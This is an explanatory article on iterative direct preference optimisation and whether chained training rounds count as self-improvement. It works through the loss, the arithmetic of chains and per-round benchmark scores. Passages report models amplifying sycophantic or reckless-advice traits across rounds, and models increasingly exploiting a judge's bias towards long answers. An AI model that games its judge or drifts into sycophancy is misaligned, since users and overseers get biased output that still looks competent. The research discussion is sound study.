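# Does repeated preference-optimisation training make a language model self-improving?

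## What a round of preference optimisation does, and what repeating it could improve

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A person or a program picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes responses like the preferred one more probable and responses like the rejected one less probable. This is part of post-training, which developers do after pre-training on a very large body of text has given the model a general command of language. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. One reason to then train on preferences is that people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert answer. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

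Many teams run DPO more than once, each time collecting new comparisons and training the model that came out of the previous run. Suppose a team starts with a model that solves 40 of 100 programming problems not used in its training. The model solves 46 after one run, 50 after a second and 52 after a third. The team has a better model, at least for problems of this kind. Does it also have a better way of making models, so that its fourth run will work better than its first would have?

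One can argue for or against calling repeated training self-improvement. The trained model writes the responses that the next run learns from, so a better model might supply better training material, and each run would then help the next. But the team ran the same script three times with the same settings, and the third run did the same thing as the first, starting from a better model. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), at Meta, raised this question for DPO pipelines in *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*. Answering it requires knowing what happens inside a run.

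### One round, from samples to checkpoint

A round is one run of preference optimisation, from making the pairs to saving a new checkpoint (a stored copy of the model's weights). A chain is a sequence of rounds in which each starts from what the previous one produced. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a chain in enough detail to follow a round through.

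The researchers began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples derived from human-written data. Some were instructions with answers, and others were examples of grading an answer. In the first DPO round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training produced four responses to each prompt, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the responses would differ. The same model then graded each response from 0 to 5 against a written list of criteria. It graded each one three times, and the researchers averaged the results because single grades varied. For each prompt, they paired the highest-graded response, as the preferred one, with the lowest-graded response, as the rejected one. They discarded pairs with equal grades, which left 3,964 pairs.

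The researchers then trained the model on those pairs with DPO. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, and Claude 2, another company's model, compared its answers to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint. The researchers used these comparisons to decide when to stop training. The checkpoint they kept started the next round, and it wrote and graded the responses for 6,942 new pairs.

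A second round differs from a longer first one because it uses fresh responses. The original pairs show the older model's mistakes, which the current model may have stopped making. Because the responses are fresh, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classes iterative DPO as an on-policy method, one that trains a model on its own current output. DPO itself doesn't require fresh responses, and Rafailov and colleagues expected many users to use existing preference datasets.

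### The loss

DPO minimises a formula that comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, developers first train a reward model to give each response a score, called its reward. They then train the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference policy. A setting called β (beta) controls the strength of the penalty. This problem has a known best solution, in which each response's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses sum to one.

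Rafailov and colleagues turned that equation round. If the reward determines the ideal model, then the model determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. They put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The leftover term is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains contains no reward model at all. For a single pair the loss is

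$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

and DPO minimises the average of ℓ over all the pairs. Here x is a prompt, y_w the preferred ("winning") response and y_l the rejected ("losing") one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference policy. The quantity ρ(y) is the log-ratio of the two: it is above 0 if training has made the response more probable and below 0 if training has made it less so. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1: σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Logarithms are natural ones.

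For a single pair, the reference policy might assign a log-probability of −40 to the preferred response and −42 to the rejected one. (These values are large and negative because long responses have tiny probabilities.) Before the first update, the model is identical to the reference policy, so both log-ratios are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Some steps later, the model assigns −38 to the preferred response and −47 to the rejected one. The log-ratios are now +2 and −5, a difference of 7. Multiplying by β, which is 0.1 in Yuan and colleagues' runs, gives 0.7. Since σ(0.7) is 0.668, the loss has fallen to −log 0.668, or 0.403.

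With β at 0.5, a difference of only 1.4 would have brought the loss down to the same figure. A small β constrains the model loosely in the sense that the model must move farther from the reference policy to reach the same loss. The updates also shrink as training proceeds. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's influence on the weights is proportional to σ of the rejected response's reward minus the preferred response's reward, so pairs that the model already orders correctly count for less. In this example, that factor starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.332.

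Two features of the formula matter when rounds are repeated. First, the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the log-probability of the preferred response had fallen to −41 and that of the rejected one to −50, the loss would still be 0.403, although the model would now be less likely to give either. Second, the formula has no term for whether a response is right, so all the information about quality comes from whatever decides which response is y_w (from here on, the judge). If the judge favours long answers, the loss goes down as the answers get longer.

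### Measuring the result

Grading during a round produces preference pairs for training, while evaluating the finished checkpoint requires tasks that the training did not use. For programming and mathematics, the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. When k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy.

The choice of k can greatly affect how models compare. A steady model that always solves the same 30 of 100 problems and never solves the other 70 has a pass@1 and a pass@4 of 30%. An erratic model with a 30% chance on every attempt at every problem also has a pass@1 of 30%, but its pass@4 is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The difference also affects training. If a test suite judges four programs per problem, the steady model yields no preference pairs, because its four programs all pass or all fail. The erratic model yields a pair on about 75 problems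 in 100. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists this kind of variability as one of three conditions for a model to improve on its own output, because selection can't help if every response to a prompt is equally good.

### What "automated" covers

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues first outlined, people labelled the pairs, but in an automated round a program labels them. The program may be a test suite that runs the code, a reward model trained on earlier human choices, or a language model with grading instructions, including the model being trained. A program may also choose the next round's settings, such as β, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the number of steps. Yuan and colleagues automated the labels but left the settings to an engineer.

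*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts automation by who validates each change. In some systems, a person reviews every change. In others, the validation signal is automatic, and people audit the outcomes and decide on deployment. In a closed loop, no person reviews anything. The survey places nearly all of the literature in the second group. However, a process can be automatic without getting better. A program that draws β and the learning rate at random before every round is fully automatic, but its hundredth draw is no more likely to be good than its first.

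### Three things a chain might improve

The team with the rising scores may have gained in any of three separate respects. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses g(s, I) for the expected gain when a process I works on a starting model s with a fixed budget. The process I, or improver, is everything that turns one checkpoint into the next. Here it consists of the data generation method, the judge, the training recipe and the rule that chooses the recipe.

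*Checkpoint gain* is how much better the model is after a round than before it. It can occur without any improvement in the training process itself. Suppose a company trains its support assistant on preference pairs about refunds, and the assistant then answers more refund questions correctly. The training script is the same, and running it again on the new assistant improves it no more than the first run did.

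*Trainability* is how much a given checkpoint gains from a fixed procedure and budget, so we study it by holding I fixed and seeing how g changes with s. Suppose a round turned the steady model above into the erratic one. Accuracy would stay at exactly 30%, so there would be no checkpoint gain, and the script would be unchanged. But the next round would have about 75 pairs to train on instead of none. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give a starker case with two states that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 from one and 0.8 from the other. Someone comparing a run from the first state with a later run from the second could easily credit the larger gain to a better method, even though the method made no difference.

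*Improver gain* is how much more a later improver achieves than an earlier one from the same checkpoint with the same budget. It compares g(s, I′) with g(s, I), keeping s the same. Suppose the programming team discovers that its test suite has been passing programs that crash on empty input, and repairs it. The model hasn't been trained since, so its score is unchanged, and a round with the old test suite would still gain six points. A round with the repaired test suite, starting from the same model, gains nine.

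The equal-budget condition excludes gains that come only from using more resources. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, observes that extra memory or a faster processor will improve almost any system without making it better at improving itself. Likewise, if a round gains more because it sampled ten times as many responses, the larger gain is not evidence that the model has become better at improving itself.

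The three are harder to separate in a real chain than in these examples, because the checkpoint is part of the improver. It writes the responses, and Yuan and colleagues also have it grade them, so that the judge can improve along with the model. In that design, training the weights also changes the data generator and the judge. Finding out whether the change is an improvement takes an experiment. One could, for instance, have the third-round model write and grade pairs for the original model, and see whether the original gains more from them than it did from its own pairs.

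### Five claims

Reports of successful chains often combine several claims. Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish five. The first is about what the chain produces, and the other four are about the process. The table applies all five to the programming team, using invented scores.

| Claim | What it asserts | Results that would fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final model outperforms the first | 40 at the start, 52 at the end |
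| Accumulation | Performance rises across the rounds | 40, 46, 50, 52; but not 40, 55, 51, 52 |
| Repeatability | The whole loop gains again when rerun from the start | A second chain ends at 51; but not at 39 |
| Improver gain | A later improver beats an earlier one from the same model at the same budget | From the original model, the first-round process gains 6 and the third-round process gains 9 |
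| Compounding | Improver gains themselves grow | Each new process beats the one before it by 1 point, then 3, then 6 |

Chen, Zhu and Zheng deny that each row of the table includes the rows above it. A loop can reliably end with a higher score than it began with, without rising at every round. A later improver can beat an earlier one when both start from the same model, even though the chain's own scores have stalled, as might happen when the model has run out of problems it can still learn to solve. A script that never changes can make the first three claims true for as long as there is something left to gain, which is why many useful systems need no better improver. Testing the claims also requires different experiments, and the team's four scores bear only on the first two.

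Compounding can also be defined by how much work each improvement takes. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026), of Google DeepMind, uses the term "recursive gain" when a system helps build a successor that takes less work to improve by a similar amount, or that improves more with the same resources. He counts this as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue across a whole sequence of systems. He also points out that progress can speed up over time while each comparable improvement takes more work than the last, provided that people and machines put in work at a rising rate. A lab that trains a new checkpoint every week instead of every month may therefore have a better improver, or it may only have more computers.

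### What "self-improvement" means, and to whom

Much of the published disagreement about these chains is about what "self-improving" means. In one common usage, a model improves itself when it learns from its own output. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used the term this way in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They had a 540-billion-parameter model answer questions without giving it the correct answers, kept the answers in which the model's own samples showed high confidence, and fine-tuned the model on those. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. The label is reasonable enough, since no correct answers came from outside and it was far from obvious that a model could improve by training on its own output.

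Song and colleagues defined this usage precisely. The model generates several responses, a verifier scores them, and training moves the model towards the ones that scored well. They call this self-improvement when the model is its own verifier. A single round can therefore qualify if the model grades its own responses, but a chain of rounds judged by a test suite or a stronger model doesn't, however much the model gains.

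Other authors reserve the term, or at least the phrase "recursive self-improvement", for a growing capacity to improve. Yampolskiy ranks ordinary self-improvement, which optimises a system within a fixed algorithm and soon meets diminishing returns, below the recursive kind, in which the system "gets better at getting better". His example of the ordinary kind is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. None of these passes adds a new optimisation to the compiler. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, based on whether the improvement mechanism has itself improved. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, likewise hold that a process can keep producing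 better systems while its own update strategy stays fixed.

Another meaning of self-improvement requires autonomy. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help, and stated that this had not yet happened. The DeepLearning.AI article *RSI Is the New AGI* reported that OpenAI wrote of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems. Sceptics replied that coding agents working under human direction were far from agents running the whole process.

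Which chains count as self-improving depends on which of these meanings is used. When engineers repair a faulty test suite by hand, the improver gets better, but nothing has improved itself in any of the senses above. When a model grades its own answers through ten rounds of an unchanging script, Song and colleagues would call it self-improvement from the first round, while Yampolskiy would ask whether the tenth round was any better at improving a model than the first.

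## Starting each round from the last checkpoint: the arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that the training process doesn't improve from one round to the next. The judge's standards and β stay fixed, and every round reaches the best result its loss allows. We can still calculate how the scores would change along such a chain, which gives us a baseline for judging the gains in real chains.

### One large step taken in small ones

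Let π₀ be the original model, r(x, y) the reward for response y to prompt x, and π₁ the best solution of the first round, with π₀ as the reference policy. In symbols,

$$\pi_1(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where ∝ means "proportional to" and takes care of the rescaling. Now let π₁ be the reference policy for the second round. The best solution of that round is π₁ times the same factor, or π₀ times the factor squared. After T rounds,

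$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}\;=\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/T)}$$

The right-hand side is the solution of a single run from the original model with β/T in place of β, so four rounds at β = 0.1 end at the same model as one round at β = 0.025.

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a supervised training method that aims at the same best solution. It identifies the chain as a form of mirror descent, an older optimisation method that penalises each step for its distance from the previous point. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and adds a convergence rate. If the original model needs C samples on average to produce a best possible response, then after T exact rounds the average reward is at most β·log(C)/T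 below the maximum, so doubling the number of rounds halves this bound. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) gives a related proof that each ideal round of iterative DPO brings the model closer to the optimal one. None of these results requires the training process itself to improve.

### The same process, different gains

Suppose a prompt has two kinds of answer, good and bad. The original model gives a good answer with probability 0.20, a good answer earns 1 unit more reward than a bad one, and β is 1. The odds of a good answer (its probability divided by the probability of a bad one) start at 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and each round multiplies them by e, about 2.718.

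| Rounds completed | Odds of a good answer | Probability of a good answer | Gain in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.200 | |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.405 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 0.649 | 0.244 |
| 3 | 5.02 | 0.834 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 13.65 | 0.932 | 0.098 |

The probability of a good answer rises more in the second round than in the first, and after that the gains shrink. Each round adds exactly 1 to the log-odds, so the unevenness comes only from converting odds into probabilities. Shu and colleagues give the general rule that, along this path, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. If answers are only good or bad, and p is the probability of a good one, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. When the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, the judge has little to choose between, so the average reward rises slowly.

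The scores alone can mislead a reader about this process, because their pattern depends on how often the original model gives a good answer. If it does so 2% of the time, the first four rounds gain 3.3, 7.8, 16.0 and 23.6 percentage points, which looks like compounding. If it starts at 60%, the first three rounds gain 20.3, 11.4 and 5.1 points, which looks like diminishing returns. A benchmark averages over many problems with different starting points, so its curve can take other shapes.

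The opposite mistake is also possible, because the gains per round can shrink even when the improver has become much better. Suppose an engineer halves β before the fourth round in the table, so that this round multiplies the odds by e² instead of e. The probability rises from 83.4% to 97.4%, a gain of 14.0 points, which is smaller than the gain in any of the first three rounds. But starting from the original model, the new recipe would gain 44.9 points in one round, and the old recipe only 20.5. The programming team's gains of 6, 4 and 2 points are therefore compatible with a process that improved, one that got worse and one that never changed.

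### Which model serves as the reference

All of this assumes that each round uses the last checkpoint as its reference policy. If every round uses the original model instead, the optimal policy in the second round is again π₀ times exp(r/β), which is π₁. In the example, the probability rises from 0.200 to 0.405 and stays there however many rounds follow. Starting the second round from the weights of π₁ doesn't change this, because in the ideal case the reference policy and the reward determine the final policy, and the starting weights affect only how training reaches it.

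*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares a fixed reference model with a moving one. According to the paper, a fixed reference keeps the search within a certain distance of the original model, while a moving one lets small steps add up, so that the chain optimises the reward itself. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, from Google, to solve mathematics problems using a Python interpreter, in three rounds with new prompts each time. Each training pair set a solution with the correct final answer against one with a wrong answer. The model started at 77.5% on GSM8K and 46.1% on MATH, a harder set of problems. It finished at 83.9% and 51.2% with a moving reference, compared with 79.9% and 48.0% with a fixed one.

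The result points in the direction the theory predicts, but the numbers don't quite match. Both chains should have had the same reference policy in the first round, so one would expect the fixed-reference chain to finish about where the moving one stood after that round, at 81.5% and 49.1%. It finished lower. Xiong and colleagues give no error ranges for the comparison, so chance may account for part of the difference. They also point out that a moving reference has a drawback, because staying close to the original model helps preserve abilities that the training problems don't exercise. Their scores measure only mathematics, so they wouldn't show losses in other areas.

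A fixed reference can also cause trouble with difficult pairs. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) arranges preference pairs in stages for models that answer questions about images. In the late stages, the original model would almost never give some of the preferred responses. As the trained model learns these responses, their log-ratios become very large. The weight that DPO gives to each pair then falls towards zero, and the model stops learning from the pair. Updating the reference keeps the ratios moderate.

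In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), each update carries one penalty for moving away from the original model and another for moving away from the latest checkpoint. If the reward stays the same, such a chain approaches a limit. With equal penalties in the example above, the log-odds would rise by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and the probability would level off at 0.649. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) changes the reference during a run, either by blending in a little of the current model at every step or by replacing the reference after a set number of steps. A single round may therefore contain a chain of its own, so we can't conclude much from the number of rounds unless we also know how the reference changed.

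### Where real chains depart from the formula

In practice, a round stops before it reaches its best solution, so the starting weights matter. If the first round got only halfway, a second round with the same fixed reference can continue towards the same target. Stopping early also weakens the equivalence between T rounds and one run with β/T. Both have the same best solution, but the single run may take far longer to reach it.

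Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt, for which the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. When they apply a basic reinforcement learning method, with a fixed reference or with none, the average reward rises steadily but the probability of the best response falls almost to zero. This can happen when a decent response is more common than the best one and gains probability faster. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. For a chain with a moving reference and a strong penalty, it grows roughly as 1/ε³, which is far smaller when ε is small. They argue that DPO with fresh samples and a fixed reference is prone to the same failure. Their guarantees for complete training procedures cover a simplified kind of model, which learns new weights for fixed features, so the size of the effect in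 a real language model is an open question.

Actual training also differs from the formula because it has only the responses in its data, while the formula raises the probability of every good response, including those no one has sampled. If a good answer has probability 0.20 and the model writes four answers, there is a 41% chance that none of them is good. Shu and colleagues show that more passes over the same data can't add a missing response.

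Fresh samples can, and here a chain has a real advantage over one long run. If a good answer has a probability of only 0.01, with the reward and β as before, 32 samples from the original model include at least one good answer 28% of the time. Spreading the 32 samples over four rounds of the ideal chain, eight per round, raises this to 90%, because the later samples come from better models. In this respect the improver does get better as the checkpoint does. But the 90% is optimistic, because it assumes that the early rounds have already made good answers more likely. The first eight samples contain a good answer only 8% of the time, so most of the early improvement would have to come from training on other prompts.

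The formula also assumes the same reward in every round. If the judge changes, the exponent becomes the sum of the separate rewards, (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/β. Anything the judges consistently reward accumulates, whether or not it relates to quality. Suppose a judge gives long answers 0.3 units of extra reward and β is 1. Each round then multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by about 1.35, which is hard to notice, but ten rounds multiply them by about 20. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes this process in iterative DPO, where noisy preferences distort one checkpoint, that checkpoint becomes the next reference, and the next round builds on the distortion. *AIPO* (2024) reports that, with the total amount of training data held constant, dividing it into rounds improved performance but also increased the model's tendency to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers. Both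 the reference and the source of the data changed from round to round, so we can't tell from this comparison which was responsible.

Finally, the formula breaks down when the judge is perfectly consistent. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of comparisons, and DPO in effect infers the difference from the win rate. But a test suite ranks the passing program higher every time, and no finite reward difference produces a win rate of 100%. Widening the gap between the two log-ratios therefore always lowers the loss, whatever the value of β. The best solution of the first round is then a model that never gives a bad answer, which leaves nothing for a second round to improve. In practice training stops long before that, and the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far the model moves in a round. Xiong and colleagues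 used pairs of this kind, in which a correct solution always beat an incorrect one. They chose when to stop by testing the model on held-out prompts, and the best checkpoint usually came after 150 to 600 steps. This is another reason not to expect their scores to match the formula closely.

### Continuing from the last checkpoint or starting again

If small steps add up because each round continues from the last, then going back to the original model every time should prevent the build-up. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with behavioural traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They examined whether a tendency such as flattery grows stronger when models train on their predecessors' outputs.

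Roe and colleagues used seven traits: a mystical and effusive tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and "misalignment", for which the training examples gave reckless financial advice. In each experiment they first gave a model one trait by training it on a small set of examples. This seeded model produced the data for the next cycle, and so on. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, graded the answers to 12 test prompts from 1 to 100 for trait strength and for coherence. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the trait score at any cycle from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seeded model's score. They chose 15 so that ordinary variation between runs wouldn't count as amplification.

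In most of the experiments, the model wrote responses and supervised fine-tuning trained the original model afresh to imitate them, so only the data passed from one cycle to the next. The traits mostly held steady or faded. Amplification sometimes occurred, but it depended on small details. With 24 seed examples, the lucky trait grew when each cycle used 30 or 40 new samples. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger samples tended to keep a trait level, in one case for 20 cycles. A version that used free-form documents instead of chat answers produced amplification in 12 of 270 runs. These results are roughly what one would expect, since a perfect imitator would have the same traits as its predecessor.

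The DPO experiments did have a push. Roe and colleagues ran them on four of the traits, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. There was no judge in the usual sense. Every pair had a response from the latest checkpoint as the preferred one and a response from the original model as the rejected one, to imitate users who always like the newer model better. The procedure was:

1. Train the original model with DPO on 100 pairs, with seed examples as the preferred responses.
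2. Sample preferred responses from the newest checkpoint and rejected responses from the original model, making between 40 and 160 pairs.
3. Run DPO on those pairs for one pass, starting from the newest checkpoint and using it as the reference policy.
4. Return to step 2 with the new checkpoint.

In the alternative version, step 3 started from the original model and used that as the reference.

When training continued from the newest checkpoint, the lucky and bliss traits grew strongly over a wide range of settings, nearly to the maximum in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely at all. The growth also occurred when the rejected responses came from the checkpoint two cycles back instead of the original model. When each cycle started again from the original model, the lucky and misanthropy scores, the two that Roe and colleagues show for this version, stayed near their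 initial level. The one exception was with a constant learning rate and a much larger dataset in each cycle, when the trait grew but stopped after the second cycle.

The steady growth required both starting each round from the last checkpoint and training on pairs that contrasted the new model with an older one. Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they trained a model on its own documents without ever restarting it. In supervised fine-tuning on the hopelessness trait, continuing from the last checkpoint gave much the same mixture of outcomes as restarting.

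Strengthening the traits made the writing somewhat worse. In the imitation experiments, amplified models often lost coherence altogether, and one "lucky" model answered mostly in emojis. The DPO models kept fairly high coherence scores, except in a few runs with low β and many pairs, but their sentences were much shorter by the fourth cycle, and some models became repetitive. Roe and colleagues consider DPO the most worrying of their settings because a model can become more biased and still appear to work.

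Roe and colleagues repeated the supervised runs that had shown amplification, using new random seeds. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 attempts that reused the same seeded model, and in 1 of 170 that also retrained the seeded model. They did not repeat the DPO runs with new seeds. Instead, they varied β, the batch size and the learning rate, and the traits still grew under many of the combinations. The DPO results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although they all come from one small model.

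It is less clear why restarting helped, because restarting should also amplify the trait if each cycle ran to its best solution. With pairs like these, DPO rewards a response to the extent that the latest checkpoint gives it more often than the original model does. If the latest checkpoint has doubled the odds of a superstitious answer, then with β at 0.4, the highest value used, a fully trained restart would raise those odds to 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7, times their original level. The next cycle would raise them further. Restarting mostly didn't amplify the trait, probably because the cycles were short. A cycle of 40 to 160 pairs moves the model only a little, and restarting discards that movement instead of building on it. The exception with the larger dataset fits this explanation. But short cycles can't fully explain the result, because raising the learning rate as much as thirtyfold in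 the restarted version produced little amplification and mostly made the models incoherent.

Restarting also changed the starting weights, the reference policy and the data all at once. The data changed because a restarted chain never produces a strongly superstitious model to write the next set of preferred responses. A reset control, which runs a later round from the original model using pairs from a late checkpoint of the continuing chain, would show what the data alone can do. Roe and colleagues scored traits, not skill at any task, so their experiment doesn't show whether the continuing models became more capable or would have gained more from further training.

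## How much successive rounds gain, and why the gains shrink

Published chains usually improve most in the first two or three rounds, then level off or decline. In the idealised chain, gains eventually shrink because a model that nearly always gives good answers has little room to improve. Real chains also slow down for other reasons, mostly to do with the training pairs.

### Scores by round

Early work on iterative DPO dealt mainly with general chat, and the resulting models gained little on reasoning problems. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to mathematics. Llama 2 70B Chat wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, and a program marked a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one. The researchers then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, using up to ten pairs per problem.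 They ran four rounds on the same problems, each time using the latest checkpoint as both the starting point and the reference policy. Accuracy on test problems rose by 17.5 percentage points in the first round and by 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 in the next three.

They also tested whether the second round helped only by adding data. One round on twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, compared with 73.1% for the ordinary first round and 78.0% for two rounds. Doubling the data therefore added 1.7 percentage points, while a second round added 4.9. But a second round introduces fresh samples, a new reference policy and further training together, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

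Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, trained two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters each. They trained a general model for three rounds, judging its outputs with a reward model that they retrained between rounds. They also trained a model specialised in mathematics for six rounds, checking its outputs against known answers.

Two chains from 2026 had more unusual tasks. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They trained it separately for three goals: fewer steps, more self-contained sub-proofs ("modularity"), and fewer outside results cited by name ("dependencies"). The score is the average improvement per theorem, using the best of 16 attempts. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026)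 trained models to reconstruct a short text from another model's activations, the numbers that a network computes as it reads. Another model, Qwen3-32B, answered questions about the original text using only the reconstruction, then graded those answers from 0 to 1. These chains ran for up to six rounds.

| Study and model | Training data and judge | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
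| Pang and colleagues: Llama 2 70B Chat | GSM8K; known answers | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% | – | – |
| Tu and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B | MATH; reward model | 56.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 65.8% | – | – | – |
| Tu and colleagues: Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 harder MATH problems; known answers | 32.0% | – | – | – | – | – | 48.2% |
| Ahuja and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, length | Research-level Lean proofs; Lean and a scoring formula | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 | – | – |
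| Same model, modularity | Same | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 | – | – |
| Same model, dependencies | Same | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | – | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues: Qwen3-4B reading Llama 3.1 8B | Short texts of six kinds; Qwen3-32B and a check on names and numbers | 0.389 | 0.472 | – | – | 0.624 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B reading Mistral Small 24B | Same | 0.411 | 0.503 | – | – | – | 0.638 | – |

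The numbered columns give the score after each round. A dash means the chain had ended or the paper gives no figure for that round. The two rows for Zhao and colleagues end at the round with the best validation score.

Tu and colleagues' general model gained more on average in its third round than in its second, but most of the third-round gain came from one of the four test sets, Minerva-Math, where accuracy rose from 28.7% to 34.2%. On the other three sets, the average gain was 6.0 points in the first round, 1.0 in the second and 0.6 in the third.

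The proof-rewriting model gained more in its second round than in its first on length and modularity. Repeating an unchanging process would produce this pattern when a model starts with very little success, as it did on modularity. The later decline is harder to explain this way, because an ideal round never makes the model worse by the judge's standard. The starting scores in the table already reflect extra information the model was given about each proof, such as the goals left after every step. On length, that information alone raised the score from 0.118 to 0.236, more than the three best rounds of training added.

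The ceiling at 100% also doesn't fully explain the slowdown that Pang and colleagues observed. An ideal chain adds the same amount to the log-odds of a good answer in every round, but their accuracies correspond to gains of 0.77, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.03. However, test problems vary in difficulty. If 18 of every 100 are beyond the model, accuracy will level off at 82% even if the process doesn't change, however well it works on the rest.

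### When the two answers in a pair cancel out

The gradient of the DPO loss shows how a pair can lose its force. It gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's weights, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Since the reference policy is frozen, differentiating the loss for one pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\,\beta\;\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_l)-\rho(y_w)]\big)\;\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

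When each round uses the last checkpoint as its reference, the σ factor starts at 0.5 for every pair in every round. Any difference in the initial signal must therefore come from the last bracket, which is the direction that makes the preferred response more probable minus the direction that makes the rejected one more probable.

A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the tokens before it. If the preferred and rejected responses begin with the same tokens, the push to raise the probability of those tokens exactly cancels the push to lower it. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. Suppose two solutions both begin by finding that she sold 24 in May, but one then adds 48 and 24 while the other gives 24 as the answer. The shared first step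 has no effect on the gradient, so the model learns from the pair only what to do next. If the two solutions were identical, the gradient would be zero.

As a model improves, its wrong solutions may come to differ from its right ones only in a late slip, so more of the text in each pair cancels out of the training signal. This can still be useful, because the remaining difference may isolate the mistake. But if the mistake was a chance arithmetic error, correcting it on one problem may help little on others.

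Pang and colleagues found that correct and incorrect solutions overlap heavily from the start. When they fine-tuned the original model on correct solutions alone, the log-probability of incorrect solutions rose almost as much as that of correct ones. They measured this on first-round pairs, so the result doesn't show whether the overlap grows in later rounds.

Preference pairs can also become less useful for training when the two answers are too easy to tell apart. In *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) examined a chain of training rounds that always treats a human-written answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. After the first round, the log-probability of the model's answers hardly changed from one round to the next, and they remained far from the human ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the large gap between the two kinds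 of answer, which they say makes the loss small and the updates weak.

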